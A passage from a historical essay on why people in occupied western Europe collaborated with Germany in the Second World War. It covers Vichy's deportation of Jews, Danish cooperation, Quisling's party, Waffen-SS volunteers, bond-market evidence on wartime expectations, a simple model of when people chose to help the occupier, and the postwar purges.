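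The bargain also failed to protect French citizens. The Germans had at first asked only for adults of working age, but French police also took about 4,000 children in the Paris round-up that month. More than three quarters of the children targeted were French, because their immigrant parents had registered them as citizens. Joly estimates that the agreement sent about 3,000 French children to their deaths that summer.

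Vichy's earlier laws had made this easier. A law of 4 October 1940 let prefects intern foreign Jews, and the Germans used it as the legal basis for their first round-up of stateless Jews in Paris in May 1941. Vichy hoped that its own anti-Jewish programme would win back French authority in the occupied zone, but Paxton found that the programme instead became "a major avenue for German influence over Vichy".

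### Michel, Paxton and the present dispute

Alain Michel, a French-born historian and rabbi who worked for almost thirty years at Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust research centre, has made the most serious recent case that Vichy partly shielded Jews in France. In a 2014 letter to the New York Review of Books, he called Vichy antisemitic and an accomplice in crime, but argued that it tried to limit the Final Solution in France and succeeded, mainly to the benefit of French Jews. He said he was building on the work of the respected Holocaust historians Raul Hilberg and Léon Poliakov. In a later interview with Alexandre Gilbert for a Times of Israel blog, he added that the Nazis had acknowledged this protection in a February 1943 exchange between Himmler and the SS chief in France.

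In his published reply, Paxton agreed with Michel that Vichy tried to have foreign Jews deported first, kept the yellow star out of the unoccupied zone, and declined to strip recently naturalised Jews of their citizenship. But he considered these gestures late, and meant more to save the regime from another humiliation than to save lives. The laws of 1940 and 1941 had applied to French Jews as fully as to foreign Jews, with very few exceptions. Vichy had confiscated their property, shut them out of many occupations, and made them register their names and addresses with the police. It also had their identity and ration cards stamped in red with the word *Juif*, which Paxton thinks was as fatal as the star.

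Paxton wrote that a third of the 76,000 Jews deported from France were French citizens. The publisher's *Table of Contents for Vichy France and the Jews* gives just over 74,000 deported, about a quarter of them citizens. By these estimates, roughly 18,000 to 25,000 of the deported Jews were French citizens.

Michel is right that Vichy treated the two groups differently and that this delayed the deportation of many French Jews, but his claim that it was a policy of protection is weaker. In September 1942, after bishops had protested, Laval asked the Germans to suspend the deportation of naturalised Jews. His refusal in August 1943 came just after the Allies had landed in Sicily and Mussolini had fallen. Joly concludes that public opinion and the course of the war were the main reasons for both decisions. Hollander similarly thinks French nationalism made it politically dangerous to deport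 citizens of any religion, and he finds no well-worked-out plan to save Jews.

Hollander and Joly disagree mainly about what collaboration made possible. Hollander believes it gave Vichy room to resist German demands, and Joly shows how little Vichy used that room when it mattered most, so they can both be right. Paxton goes further and calls Vichy's sovereignty "a negotiating liability rather than a negotiating asset". Because Vichy's leaders wanted the regime to survive so that they could carry out the National Revolution, the Germans could extract concessions by threatening it. Paxton suspects that a German governor might have got less out of France. Like Aron's claim, this is a guess about what would have happened otherwise, but it fits the offers that Vichy made without being asked.

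Specialists now mostly reject the shield argument, but people keep reviving it. In *Le savoir des victimes*, a review of Joly's book of the same name, Anne Roche (2026) describes who stood to gain from it after 1945. They included former ministers and officials, as well as people who had acquired Jewish property or moved into Jewish families' flats, and who formed associations to defend what they had taken. Few people call themselves Pétainists today, but the far-right writer and politician Éric Zemmour has given the argument a large new audience.

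Joly says that a history approved only by non-specialists and one political camp is almost certainly unsound. He is not neutral, since Berlière's co-author, Emmanuel de Chambost, calls him a "Grand Inquisitor" in the book Joly was reviewing. The minutes of July 1942 and the dates of the deportations are better reasons to doubt the claim that the state shielded the population than Joly's opinion of its supporters.

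### When a local government could protect people

Hollander's bargaining argument still helps to explain when a local government could protect people, though it does not vindicate Vichy. He later developed it in *Hegemony and the Holocaust* (2017), a book on eight countries. A government can protect people only if the occupier needs something from it that would be hard to take by force, and wants that more than whatever the government is refusing. The need also has to last. Hungary's Jews lost most of their protection in 1944, when Germany stopped trusting Hungary as an ally.

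Local control can protect a minority from the occupier only if the government also wants to protect them, or at least has something to lose by giving them up. Bulgaria let Germany deport about 11,400 Jews from the Greek and Yugoslav territories it had just acquired, but kept nearly 50,000 in Bulgaria itself. Romania held back many of its Jews from deportation, partly because its leaders could tax and extort them, yet Hollander counts more than 285,000 Jews from Romania among the victims. Some Romanians killed with such zeal that German officers had to restrain them.

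Denmark came closest to meeting all these conditions until August 1943. Germany wanted a quiet country and a steady supply of Danish food, and the existing government could provide both with few German officials supervising it. The cabinet came from elected parties and had no plan to rebuild Denmark along authoritarian lines, so it had less reason than Vichy to concede whatever Germany demanded in order to stay in power. It kept refusing to introduce anti-Jewish laws, and Hollander records no Jewish victims in Denmark before 29 August 1943.

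Danish cooperation also did harm. Danish farms helped feed the German war effort, and cooperation did not protect everyone in Denmark. In October 1943 the Germans sent about 150 of the communists whom the Danish police had arrested to the Stutthof concentration camp. Hollander also points out that governments which worked with Germany indirectly prolonged the suffering of Jews elsewhere in Europe. A Danish minister could reasonably claim to have protected people in Copenhagen, but a full account would also have to include the harm to people in other occupied cities, such as Warsaw.

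The Germans tried to arrest the Danish Jews a few weeks after the cabinet stopped governing, but about 7,000 Jews escaped by boat to Sweden with the help of neighbours, fishermen and policemen. The Germans deported fewer than 500, most of whom survived. The cabinet could not take credit for the escape, but it had delayed the arrests by more than three years, and in that time it had not registered Jews, marked their papers or driven them out of their jobs.

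## Ideological conviction: collaborationist parties and SS volunteers

Every occupied country in western and northern Europe had people who wanted Germany to win the war, unlike the Danish ministers who worked with it. These people fit Hoffmann's category of collaborationism, and some had admired Hitler or Mussolini long before German troops arrived. Their parties grew quickly under the occupation, but it is much less clear how many of the new members shared their beliefs.

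### Quisling and the Norwegian teachers

Vidkun Quisling, an army officer, was Norway's minister of defence from 1931 to 1933 and made his name by accusing the Labour movement of planning a revolution. In May 1933 he and his supporters founded Nasjonal Samling ("National Gathering", or NS). Its programme promised a government independent of political parties, debt relief for farmers, protection for Christianity and a ban on spreading class hatred. It also called for ties with peoples related to Norwegians by culture and race.

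Few Norwegians voted for Nasjonal Samling (NS), which won 2.2 percent of the vote in 1933, 1.8 percent in 1936, and no seats either time. After the second defeat, the members quarrelled and many left. By most counts, the party had around 2,000 members when the war began, but according to DigitaltMuseum, an online catalogue of Norwegian museum collections, it probably had only a few hundred by April 1940.

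Quisling travelled to Berlin in December 1939 and met Hitler. On 9 April 1940, with German troops in Oslo and the government gone, he went to the radio studios, declared himself prime minister and ordered Norwegians to stop resisting. King Haakon VII said that he would abdicate rather than appoint him, the real government refused to step down, and the fighting continued. The Germans had hoped for an orderly surrender, and Quisling had made one less likely. They removed him on 15 April, and the Norwegian Supreme Court appointed a council to run civil affairs in the occupied areas.

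His party, NS, got a second chance that September, when Terboven, the Reich commissioner, banned all other parties and gave it most of the ministries. Quisling had no post until 1 February 1942, when he became minister president of a "national government", but Terboven kept the final say.

Quisling wanted to replace parliament with an assembly of occupational groups, and he began with the teachers. Within days of taking office, his government created a compulsory teachers' union under an NS leader and required children to serve in the party's youth organisation. If this had worked, the party would have controlled how every Norwegian child grew up. By the usual estimates, 8,000 to 10,000 of the country's roughly 12,000 teachers sent in near-identical letters refusing to take part. The government closed the schools for a month, and parents protested in large numbers. In March the police arrested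 about 1,100 male teachers, and the authorities shipped more than 600 of them to Kirkenes, in the far north, for forced labour alongside Soviet prisoners.

The other teachers still refused to join. The schools reopened, and the government gave up trying to turn the union into a political body. In May, Quisling told a group of teachers that they had ruined everything for him, and the last prisoners came home in November. His ministers could issue any law that Terboven allowed, but they had far too few believers to replace the teachers who refused to carry it out.

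### The size of the movements

NS had about 22,000 members in December 1940 and peaked at 43,400 adult members in November 1943, according to DigitaltMuseum. At that peak, roughly one in seventy of Norway's approximately three million inhabitants belonged to the party.

Similar movements existed in the Netherlands, Belgium and France. Mussert's NSB was the Dutch equivalent of NS. In Belgium, the Vlaams Nationaal Verbond (VNV) wanted to free Flanders from the Belgian state, and Rex, led by Léon Degrelle, recruited mainly among French speakers. The two largest pro-Nazi parties in France were Jacques Doriot's Parti populaire français (PPF) and Marcel Déat's Rassemblement national populaire (RNP). Many members of the Milice, Vichy's paramilitary force, had belonged to one of these parties.

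The Norwegian figure below comes from DigitaltMuseum. The others are rounded estimates of the sort found in general histories. They are less reliable because party leaders exaggerated their numbers to impress the Germans and many members stopped paying dues without resigning.

| Movement | Where | Peak membership | Date of peak | Share of population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NS | Norway | 43,400 | November 1943 | 1.4% |
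| NSB | Netherlands | about 100,000 | 1941–43 | about 1.1% |
| VNV | Flanders | about 50,000 | 1941–42 | about 1.1% |
| Rex | French-speaking Belgium | under 20,000 | 1941–42 | about 0.5% or less |
| PPF | France | 30,000–50,000 | 1942–43 | about 0.1% |
| RNP | France | 20,000–30,000 | 1941–42 | under 0.1% |
| Milice | France | 25,000–30,000 | early 1944 | under 0.1% |

The French parties look especially weak. One likely reason is that a Frenchman who disliked the republic, the Jews and the communists already had a government in Vichy that shared his views, under a leader he probably admired, so he didn't need to join a small party in Paris. A Norwegian sympathiser had only NS, and a Dutch one had only the NSB.

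Membership is also an imperfect measure of belief, since it could bring advantages and many sympathisers never joined anything. The Danish parliamentary election of March 1943 is a better measure. It was held by secret ballot while Denmark's own government was still in office, and nearly 90 percent of voters took part. After three years of German occupation, the Danish Nazi party, the DNSAP, got about 2 percent of the vote, hardly more than in 1939. The result may slightly understate its support, because the war was by then going badly for Germany, but a Dane who believed in Nazism could have voted for the party at no risk.

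Prewar elections suggest conviction was more common in some countries than in others. The NSB won almost 8 percent of the vote in the provincial elections of 1935 but only about 4 percent in the national election two years later. Rex fell from 11.5 percent of the Belgian vote in 1936 to 4.4 percent in 1939. Among the movements in the table that had contested elections, only the VNV was still gaining when the Germans arrived. The others had already lost in open elections, and the occupation gave their leaders a way back into politics.

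In Norway, pre-war members made up at most about 6 percent of NS at its peak, even using the higher estimate of some 2,500. Many of the newcomers could have been sympathisers rather than opportunists. NS had almost 28,000 voters in 1933, more than it had members at the end of 1940, and some of those voters may have seen no point in joining a party that always lost. Some of the new support came from people who expected Germany to win.

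### Who joined

Members came from several classes. Before the war, NS attracted army officers, students and professionals, and the NSB did well among shopkeepers, clerks and farmers hurt by the Depression. After 1940 both parties took in more workers and young people. NS was strongest in and around Oslo and in eastern Norway, and about a third of its members were women. The typical VNV member was Catholic, lower middle class and already a Flemish nationalist. Rex began as a Catholic protest against corrupt politicians, but many of its respectable supporters left before the war or early in it, and poorer recruits from the industrial towns replaced them.

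Danish Nazism was strong in southern Jutland, near the German border, where the party leader Frits Clausen worked as a doctor. Djursaa (1980), in *Who were the Danish Nazis?*, set out to compare the membership of the Danish Nazi party (DNSAP) with the Danish population and with Quisling's party. She asked whether "imitator fascism", meaning movements that copied a foreign model, appealed to the same sort of people in different countries. Local differences in the Netherlands, Belgium and Norway give some reason to doubt that it did.

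Collaborators' earlier politics are probably a better guide to their motives than their class is. Flemish nationalists had resented the Belgian state since before Nazism existed, and a few had already worked with the German occupiers during the First World War. In France, some of the best-known collaborationists came from the left. Doriot had been mayor of Saint-Denis, a working-class suburb of Paris, and a leading communist until the party expelled him in 1934. Déat had been a socialist member of parliament and opposed going to war over Danzig in 1939. Darnand, who led the Milice, had been a decorated soldier and a far-right activist.

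They also disagreed about what a German victory should bring. Mussert hoped for a larger Dutch state including Flanders, while an SS-minded faction in his party wanted the Netherlands to become part of a Germanic empire. The VNV competed with DeVlag, an SS-backed Flemish movement that favoured annexation by Germany. NS members argued over whether their first loyalty was to Quisling's Norway or to Hitler. Many of these people were sincere nationalists who expected Germany to give their nation what its own politics had not.

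### Foreign volunteers in the Waffen-SS

Fighting for Germany took more commitment than belonging to a party. The Waffen-SS, the military branch of the SS, fought alongside the regular army and recruited abroad from early in the war. Nazi doctrine treated the Germans as one of several Germanic peoples related by blood, so Himmler regarded Danes, Norwegians, Dutchmen and Flemings as natural recruits. Between 45,000 and 50,000 Germanic volunteers joined from the late 1930s to 1945, according to Christensen, Poulsen and Smith (2023), in *Germanic and Western European Volunteers in the Waffen-SS*. They count 23,000 to 25,000 Dutchmen, about 10,000 Flemings, and about 6,000 each from Denmark and Norway, along with a few Britons, Swiss and Swedes.

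Relative to population, these numbers are surprisingly close, at roughly 1.5 to 3 volunteers per thousand inhabitants in all four places, although the Danes lived under the mildest occupation in Europe and the Dutch under a German commissioner. The form of German rule seems to have affected volunteering less than it affected what governments could refuse.

Kenneth Estes's *A European Anabasis* covers a wider group of about 100,000 West Europeans who fought against the Soviet Union in either the German army or the Waffen-SS. Two thirds came from Spain and the Netherlands. If the Dutch numbered about 24,000, then more than 40,000 were Spaniards, whose country Germany never occupied. The Soviet Union had armed the losing side in Spain's recent civil war, and many of the Spanish volunteers wanted to continue that fight. People therefore volunteered in large numbers even without an occupation.

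Most foreigners in the Waffen-SS should not be counted with these men. Germany called its Latvian and Estonian units volunteer legions but filled them largely by conscription from 1943 on. It also drafted men from Alsace, which it had annexed from France, and large numbers of ethnic Germans in Yugoslavia, Hungary and Romania. Other foreigners in German uniform were prisoners who had enlisted to stay alive. Several hundred thousand foreigners served in the Waffen-SS, but that total is a very poor measure of how many people believed in the cause.

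Ethnic Germans are hard to classify even where nobody drafted them. The German minority in southern Jutland had about 30,000 people at the start of the war, and its leaders helped organise recruitment. By the usual estimate, it supplied around 1,500 of the 6,000 Danish citizens in the Waffen-SS. That would be about 5 percent of the minority, dozens of times the rate among other Danes. Some of these men probably regarded Germany as their own country, and a healthy young man would have found it awkward to stay at home in a small community whose leaders were calling for volunteers.

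### Why they volunteered

According to Estes, western European volunteers came mainly from the urban working class. He finds that they had mixed motives, including ideology, a taste for adventure, hope of personal advantage and a desire for better food. He rejects the Nazi claim that they were a European army defending Western civilisation against Bolshevism. The Copenhagen Post's *Traitor Danes* (2016) gives a similar picture of Denmark, where recruits came from many parts of society and some joined out of Nazi conviction and others for money.

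Ideology may have mattered more than such lists suggest, because fascist parties did much of the recruiting. In the summer of 1940 the SS recruited secretly in Denmark, because recruiting there broke an agreement between Germany and the Danish government. *Forført til landsforræderi* ("Seduced into Treason"), a Danish article on the campaign, describes how the SS hid it even from the German army. Clausen authorised DNSAP leaders to help. The VNV and the NSB later recruited for the Flemish and Dutch units, and NS did so for the Norwegian ones. Many volunteers in all four groups had belonged to one of these parties or grown up in a family that supported one.

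Party membership before enlistment is reasonably good evidence of conviction, but the number of party members among the volunteers also partly reflects how the SS recruited. A party member heard about the offer at a meeting, from people he knew, and his friends might be signing up too. An equally fanatical anti-communist who belonged to no party might never have met a recruiter in 1940.

The Copenhagen Post reports that few Danes volunteered at first, but that the numbers rose after Germany attacked the Soviet Union in June 1941. Anti-communism is the obvious explanation, and it clearly motivated some volunteers. Christian Frederik von Schalburg, who commanded the Free Corps Denmark in 1942, was born in Russia to a Danish father, and his family fled the revolution when he was a boy. He became an officer in the Danish royal guard and led the DNSAP's youth movement before joining the SS. He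 died in Russia in June 1942.

But Germany also set up national legions that summer, so a man could now serve with his own countrymen, under officers who spoke his language. The Danish army also allowed its regular officers to join, which made enlisting look less like treason. The Free Corps's first commander, Christian Peder Kryssing, was an artillery officer who opposed communism and had never belonged to the Nazi party. The SS removed him after a few months, partly because he was too lukewarm about Nazism. Men like Kryssing might well have stayed at home if they could only have joined a German regiment.

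Volunteers who joined the Germans to fight a shared enemy still cared how the Germans treated them. In Norway, recruiters used the memory of the Winter War of 1939–40, when the Soviet Union had attacked Finland and many Norwegians had sympathised with the Finns. They led volunteers to expect that they would fight in Finland under Norwegian command, but the legion went to the siege lines outside Leningrad. Estes finds that the Norwegians, after an initial wave of enthusiasm, held back altogether. Flemish volunteers complained that German instructors insulted them and that promises of Flemish officers had mostly not been kept. The VNV's leaders stopped recruiting for the Waffen-SS in 1943, though they did not break with Germany.

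Pay and food are harder to assess. A private's wages and an allowance for his family would have mattered to an unemployed Dutch labourer in 1941. But they cannot have been enough on their own for most people, because very few of the many unemployed men enlisted. Germany also offered paid work in its factories, where the risk of dying was much lower. Money seems more likely to have helped persuade men who already had no strong objection to the cause.

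At their trials, volunteers had the same reasons as other defendants to play down their beliefs. By the 1950s western Europe had joined an alliance against the Soviet Union, and anti-communism had become a respectable motive for a veteran to claim. Their later accounts therefore probably make Nazi belief look rarer than it was.

### Pétain's regiments at Verdun

Most studies of conviction have to work backwards from people who had already joined. *Heroes and Villains* (Cagé, Dagorret and colleagues, 2021), later published in the American Economic Review, starts from an event twenty-four years before the occupation and examines whether French towns whose men had served under Pétain in the First World War produced more collaborators in the Second.

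The Battle of Verdun lasted from February to December 1916, and Pétain became a national hero for holding the city during its first months. The French army rotated infantry regiments through the battle to spare them, so many served under him and others did not, for reasons unrelated to politics. Because each regiment had a home area, the economists could link it to particular municipalities. The municipalities whose regiments served under Pétain had been similar to the others before the war, so any political difference that appeared afterwards could plausibly be due to the connection with him.

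They compared how the two groups of municipalities voted between the wars, and used newly declassified intelligence files to see where the active collaborators of 1940 to 1944 came from. The municipalities connected to Pétain had 7 percent more collaborators per inhabitant than similar ones without the connection. The effect was about the same for joining fascist parties, German forces, or the paramilitaries who hunted Jews and resisters, and for economic collaboration.

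*Heroes and Villains* reports that voting in the two groups began to diverge after the First World War, particularly after Pétain openly adopted authoritarian views. This timing suggests that people followed a man they trusted as his politics changed. It would be hard to explain if the experience of Verdun alone had turned the soldiers against democracy. Most of the veterans were too old to fight by 1940, but the effect also spread to others, presumably through families and neighbours.

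An increase of only 7 percent means that nearly all French collaborators would have collaborated without this particular link to Pétain, although he may have influenced the whole country in ways that a comparison between towns cannot detect. A difference between municipalities also cannot show what any one person believed. The similar result for economic collaborators casts further doubt on conviction as the explanation, because a contractor could sell cement to the Germans without any ideological commitment. Cagé and colleagues write of heroes "legitimizing" extreme behaviour, which would cover both ideological and economic collaboration. Pétain's example may have converted some people to authoritarian ideas and merely reassured others that dealing with Germany was respectable. The files may also be incomplete, because intelligence officers could list only the collaborators they knew about.

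Quisling had no comparable reputation to draw on, and the king and the elected government were calling for resistance.

### Enemies at home

Pétain's supporters thought of themselves as French nationalists. *Nationalism, Collaboration, and Resistance* (Kocher, Lawrence and Monteiro 2018) argues that nationalism can lead to resistance, acquiescence or active collaboration with an invader, depending on what else political leaders want. French nationalism was strong in 1940, and France could have kept fighting from its empire with its fleet intact, but its leaders chose an armistice and then collaboration. Resisters were nationalists too, so nationalism cannot explain why people ended up on opposite sides.

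Domestic politics explains the choice better, in their view. Much of the French right saw the left as the more dangerous enemy. In 1936 the Popular Front, an alliance of socialists, communists and radicals, had won the election and made Léon Blum, a Jewish socialist, prime minister. The strikes that followed frightened employers and conservatives, many of whom later blamed his government for the defeat. Right-wing nationalists expected Germany to win anyway, so they could use the occupation to crush their opponents at home.

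Vichy's actions in its first two years fit this account. It dissolved the national trade union federations, removed elected mayors and put Blum on trial for leaving France unprepared for war. In June 1942 Laval told the country that he wished for a German victory because without it Bolshevism would take hold everywhere. Many listeners were appalled, but he treated Bolshevism as a greater danger than German domination, as the theory would predict.

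The same reasoning applies outside France. Quisling had been attacking the Norwegian Labour Party for years before he attacked the king's government, and the VNV's main opponent was the Belgian state. All of them saw the Germans defeat an enemy they already had. People could reason this way without much admiration for Nazism. A French conservative could dislike Germans, think Hitler vulgar and still prefer his victory to another Popular Front.

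Rivalry does not explain everyone's choice. De Gaulle was a conservative officer, and some of the earliest resisters came from the nationalist right. Déat had spent most of his career on the left, and many former pacifists followed him because they thought no cause was worth another war. Kocher and colleagues also draw their evidence from a single country, where the defeat discredited the left and brought Pétain to power at the same time. Their argument explains why collaboration could appeal to the right as a group, but an individual conservative still had to judge whether the Germans would stay.

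## Expecting Germany to win

On 17 June 1940 Pétain told the French on the radio that the fighting had to stop. According to a Law & Liberty review of Robert Gildea's history of the French resistance, the closest thing to a consensus among French citizens that year was that Pétain was right to advise surrender. Resistance groups formed at once but were weak. Someone who disliked the Germans could still decide to work with them because the war looked almost over.

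If people collaborated because they expected Germany to win, they should have collaborated less as that expectation faded. Checking this requires knowing when people changed their minds about the war and, separately, when they changed their behaviour.

### What investors expected

Bond prices are one record of expectations that nobody could revise afterwards. The price of a government bond falls when investors doubt that the government will repay it. *History as Reflected in Capital Markets* (Frey and Kucher, 2000) uses the monthly prices of bonds that European governments had issued in Switzerland, where people could trade them freely during most of the war. The bonds were in Swiss francs, so inflation in Germany did not affect their value. Frey and Kucher used a statistical procedure to find the months when a country's bonds shifted relative to the others, rather than picking important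 dates in advance, and then looked for what had happened in those months.

German bonds lost 39 percent of their value when Germany invaded Poland. The Swiss exchange closed in May and June 1940, and by the time it reopened French bonds had lost 31 percent and Belgian bonds 35 percent. German bonds recovered to about their prewar level but no higher, which may mean investors expected peace and a return to normal business. German bonds began a lasting decline in the second half of 1941. They dropped 5 percent in December 1941, when the United States entered the war, and 7 percent in November 1942, when the Red Army encircled the Germans at Stalingrad. The German surrender there three months later had no measurable effect on bond prices.

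Investors in Zurich were therefore losing confidence in Germany while its armies were still advancing on Moscow. They kept some confidence in France. French bonds rose from 1940 to the end of 1945 and never fell below a fifth of their face value, even though France stopped paying interest in November 1942.

These prices cannot be converted into a probability of German victory. Germany could have won and refused to pay its foreign creditors, or lost and paid them later, as it eventually did. German bonds fell by another 34 percent in February 1945, when the Allies agreed at Yalta to divide the country into occupation zones. By then few investors can have expected Germany to win, so they were presumably worried that no German government would be left to pay them. Nobody knows who the investors were, but in neutral Switzerland they had access to reliable news, unlike a clerk in Oslo reading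 a censored newspaper. Waldenström and Frey's *How Government Bond Prices Reflect Wartime Events* is a similar study of the Stockholm market, which also traded Danish and Norwegian bonds. It found that the outbreak of war depressed prices heavily there too.

Oosterlinck (2003), in *The bond market and the legitimacy of Vichy France*, studied investors living under the occupation by comparing the price of older French government bonds with that of bonds issued by Vichy. Both were French debts, but a government that took over after a German defeat might refuse to honour Vichy's. The price gap therefore reflected French investors' views on the war and on who would govern France after it. Sudden changes in the gap matched political events more closely than battles. French officials had the same reason to care about politics, because their jobs and pensions depended on which French government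 survived.

### Joining, waiting and striking

Norwegian party membership is ambiguous evidence for the expectation theory. NS gained around 2,400 members a month between the invasion and December 1940, but only about 600 a month over the next three years, which fits the theory. However, most of those who joined in 1940 did so after Terboven made NS the only legal party in late September. A Norwegian who joined in October may have expected Germany to win, or may have noticed that the party now controlled appointments.

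The later membership figures fit this explanation less well. NS membership peaked in November 1943, nine months after the surrender at Stalingrad. Lapsed members inflate such totals, but some Norwegians must still have been joining when Germany was clearly in trouble. The Dutch and Flemish parties stopped growing earlier, but none of these parties lost members nearly as fast as Germany's prospects worsened.

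The Vichy government monitored public opinion in France through regular reports from its prefects, who ran the departments, and through censors who opened private letters and listened to telephone calls. The historian Pierre Laborie, who studied these reports, found that the public turned against collaboration early, well before it lost its respect for Pétain. In August 1941 Pétain complained on the radio that he felt an "ill wind" rising in several regions. German armies were then deep inside the Soviet Union, so the public had turned against collaboration before Germany was losing. Many people hoped for a British victory long before they had good reason to expect one.

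Most people who disliked collaboration, however, did not join the resistance. They avoided taking either side until the outcome of the war was clearer. The French called this *attentisme* (waiting to see), and both sides complained about it. Collaborationists in Paris accused Vichy's own ministers of it, while resisters thought their neighbours would find the courage to act only when the Allies arrived.

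In Denmark, opinion and behaviour changed within a few months. In the March 1943 election, more than 90 percent of voters chose the parties in the cabinet that was cooperating with Germany. In August, strikes spread through the provincial towns even though the government and unions told people to go back to work. By the usual count, acts of sabotage rose from about 120 in 1942 to nearly 1,000 in 1943.

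The strikers had local grievances, such as German guards at a shipyard in Odense and a curfew in Esbjerg. But Danes had had grievances against the Germans for three years, and the strikes came just after the Allies had landed in Sicily, Mussolini had fallen and British bombers had destroyed much of Hamburg. Many Danes thought the war might end that year, though it went on for almost two more years. Of the three countries, Denmark most clearly supports the idea that expectations affect behaviour, although it is better evidence about resistance than about collaboration.

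### A threshold for helping

A simple model helps to separate expectations from the other things that changed. Suppose a person must choose between helping the occupier and refusing. Let *p* be the chance that the occupier wins, *R* the reward for having helped if it wins, *S* the punishment for having helped if it loses, and *C* the immediate harm from refusing, such as losing a job, which the person suffers whoever wins.

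- Helping is worth *pR* − (1 − *p*)*S* on average.
- Refusing is worth −*C*.

Helping is therefore better when *pR* − (1 − *p*)*S* is greater than −*C*, which rearranges to:

*p* > (*S* − *C*) / (*R* + *S*)

The right-hand side is the *threshold probability*, the chance of the occupier's victory above which helping looks better than refusing. With *R* = 2, *S* = 6 and *C* = 2, it is 4/8, or 0.5, so the person helps if they think the occupier is more likely than not to win. If the cost of refusing rises to 4, the threshold falls to 2/8, or 0.25, and the person may help even if they think the occupier will probably lose. If the cost of refusing stays at 2 but the punishment rises to 10, the threshold rises to 8/12, or about 0.67.

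Two people who think Germany is equally likely to win can make opposite choices because one has more to lose by refusing. If someone would lose more by refusing than by being punished later for collaborating, they help no matter who they think will win. Someone else might be confident of a German victory and still refuse because the reward for helping is small and they have little to lose by saying no.

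Suppose people can also keep their heads down and wait, at a loss of only 1, perhaps through missed promotions. Then *C* becomes 1, because helping now has to beat waiting rather than refusing. With *R* = 2 and *S* = 6, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 5/8, or about 0.63. Someone who puts the occupier's chances at 55 percent would help if forced to choose between helping and refusing, but would rather wait. An occupier therefore has a reason to demand visible commitments, such as oaths and party cards, which make waiting a worse option.

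The model leaves out conscience, hatred and loyalty. It also has four quantities that nobody can observe, so almost any choice can be made to fit after the fact by picking the right values. Lemmes found that French companies followed several overlapping and partly contradictory logics at once, and there is no reason to think individuals were simpler. The model is more useful for predicting which way behaviour should move when one quantity changes and the others stay the same.

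### What collaborators paid when Germany lost

The *purge*, meaning the trials, dismissals and killings of collaborators during and after liberation, gives some idea of *S*. The figures are rounded, like those in general histories, and depend on which courts and penalties one counts.

| Country | People punished by courts | Per 1,000 inhabitants | Nationals executed after trial |
|---|---|---|---|
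| Norway | about 46,000 | 15 | 25 |
| Netherlands | about 65,000 | 7 | about 40 |
| France | about 97,000 | 2.4 | about 1,500 |

Norway punished a far larger share of its people than France did because it made party membership an offence. Most members were fined and lost some civil rights for several years, and about 18,000 people were sentenced to prison. Dutch authorities arrested well over 100,000 people in 1945 and held many of them for months in harsh camps before any trial. French courts sentenced almost 7,000 people to death, but more than half of them had fled, and de Gaulle pardoned most of the others. About 9,000 more French people were killed without a proper trial, many of them by resistance fighters before or during the liberation. France released most of its remaining prisoners under amnesties in 1951 and 1953.

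A collaborator's expected punishment therefore depended heavily on what he had done and where. If losing a job counts as 2, an ordinary Norwegian party member might have put his punishment at only 3. With a reward of 2, his threshold would be 0.2. A member of the Milice who expected a firing squad might have put his punishment at 20, for a threshold of about 0.82. The numbers are invented, but they show how a party whose members calculated this way could keep passive members after Germany's chances had fallen too low to attract new killers.

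People in 1940 had no such figures. There were no purge courts yet, and few collaborators can have imagined that a government in exile would come back to try them. The Norwegian government in London issued its main rules for punishing party members in December 1944 and applied them to anyone who had belonged to NS after 8 April 1940. A man who joined in autumn 1940 did so without knowing the penalty. He might have underestimated *S* as badly as he overestimated *p*.

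Pierre Pucheu, a former Vichy interior minister, travelled to North Africa in 1943 with a safe-conduct from a French general and offered to fight for the Allies. The French authorities in Algiers arrested him instead, and a firing squad shot him in March 1944. His execution could deter people from starting to help Germany, but it also showed those who had already helped that changing sides might not save them.

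### Changes in the cost of refusing

On 16 February 1943, two weeks after the German surrender at Stalingrad, Vichy ordered young men to do two years of compulsory labour, starting with those born between 1920 and 1922. For most, this meant working in Germany. Perhaps 200,000 men went into hiding rather than obey. Some joined the *maquis*, the armed bands in the hills and forests, which grew rapidly that year.

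This may have been due to the draft as well as Stalingrad. A young man who could previously obey by staying at home and doing nothing now had to leave his family and work in factories that the Allies were bombing. In the model, a hardship that comes with helping has the same effect as an equal reduction in *C*, the penalty for refusing. If *R* = 2, *S* = 6 and *C* = 2, adding a hardship of 2 to helping cancels out the penalty and raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75. A man who thought Germany had a 60 percent chance of winning would therefore have obeyed in January and gone into hiding in March without changing his mind about the war.

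Bad news from the front should have influenced men of forty about as much as men of twenty-two, but the early maquis were mostly men of draft age. The draft therefore probably explains more of the maquis's sudden growth than the battle does. But expectations must have mattered too, because hiding in a barn makes more sense to someone who thinks the war will end within a year or two than to someone who expects Germany to rule France for the rest of his life. Most of the men who evaded the draft never took up arms. They hid on farms or with relatives and waited, as many older people did.

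The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas argues in *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006) that collaboration depends mostly on which armed group controls the area. Much of his evidence comes from villages in southern Greece in 1943 and 1944. A group that holds a village can protect those who help it and punish those who don't, so even people who dislike the group will cooperate. A villager who expected Germany to lose in a year still had to deal with whichever group held his village. Germany's chances in the war were the same for every village, so they cannot explain why neighbouring villages behaved differently.

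Some Greeks also took up arms for Germany. The collaborationist government in Athens created the Security Battalions in 1943, and they grew in 1944, when Germany was plainly losing. Kalyvas attributes much of this growth to violence by the communist-led resistance, which led some people to seek German protection.

Control might also explain how Vichy's leaders acted when the Allies landed in North Africa in November 1942. Admiral Darlan, who had offered Germany the use of French bases the year before, happened to be in Algiers and changed sides within days of American troops taking the city. Pétain had the same news but stayed in Vichy as German troops moved into the south. Kocher and colleagues point out that Vichy kept collaborating despite opportunities to defect. Pétain could still have flown to Algiers, as some of his advisers urged, so control made his choice easier to predict but did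 not force it.

### The dispute over the demarcation line

The effect of control is hard to separate from other causes because an occupier does not place its troops at random. In *Political Devolution and Resistance to Foreign Rule*, Ferwerda and Miller (2014) thought they had found an exception in the line between occupied France and the zone governed by Vichy. If the Germans drew the line more or less arbitrarily at the local level, then the *communes* (municipalities) just north and south of it should have been much the same except in who governed them. Any sharp difference in resistance at the line would then be due to who governed.

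Ferwerda and Miller found that giving French authorities control significantly lowered resistance. They attribute this to co-optation. Political groups that shared power under Vichy had less reason to resist, and violent resistance was greater in areas dominated by groups that Vichy excluded. Germany's prospects were the same on both sides of the demarcation line, so on this account local politics changed people's behaviour.

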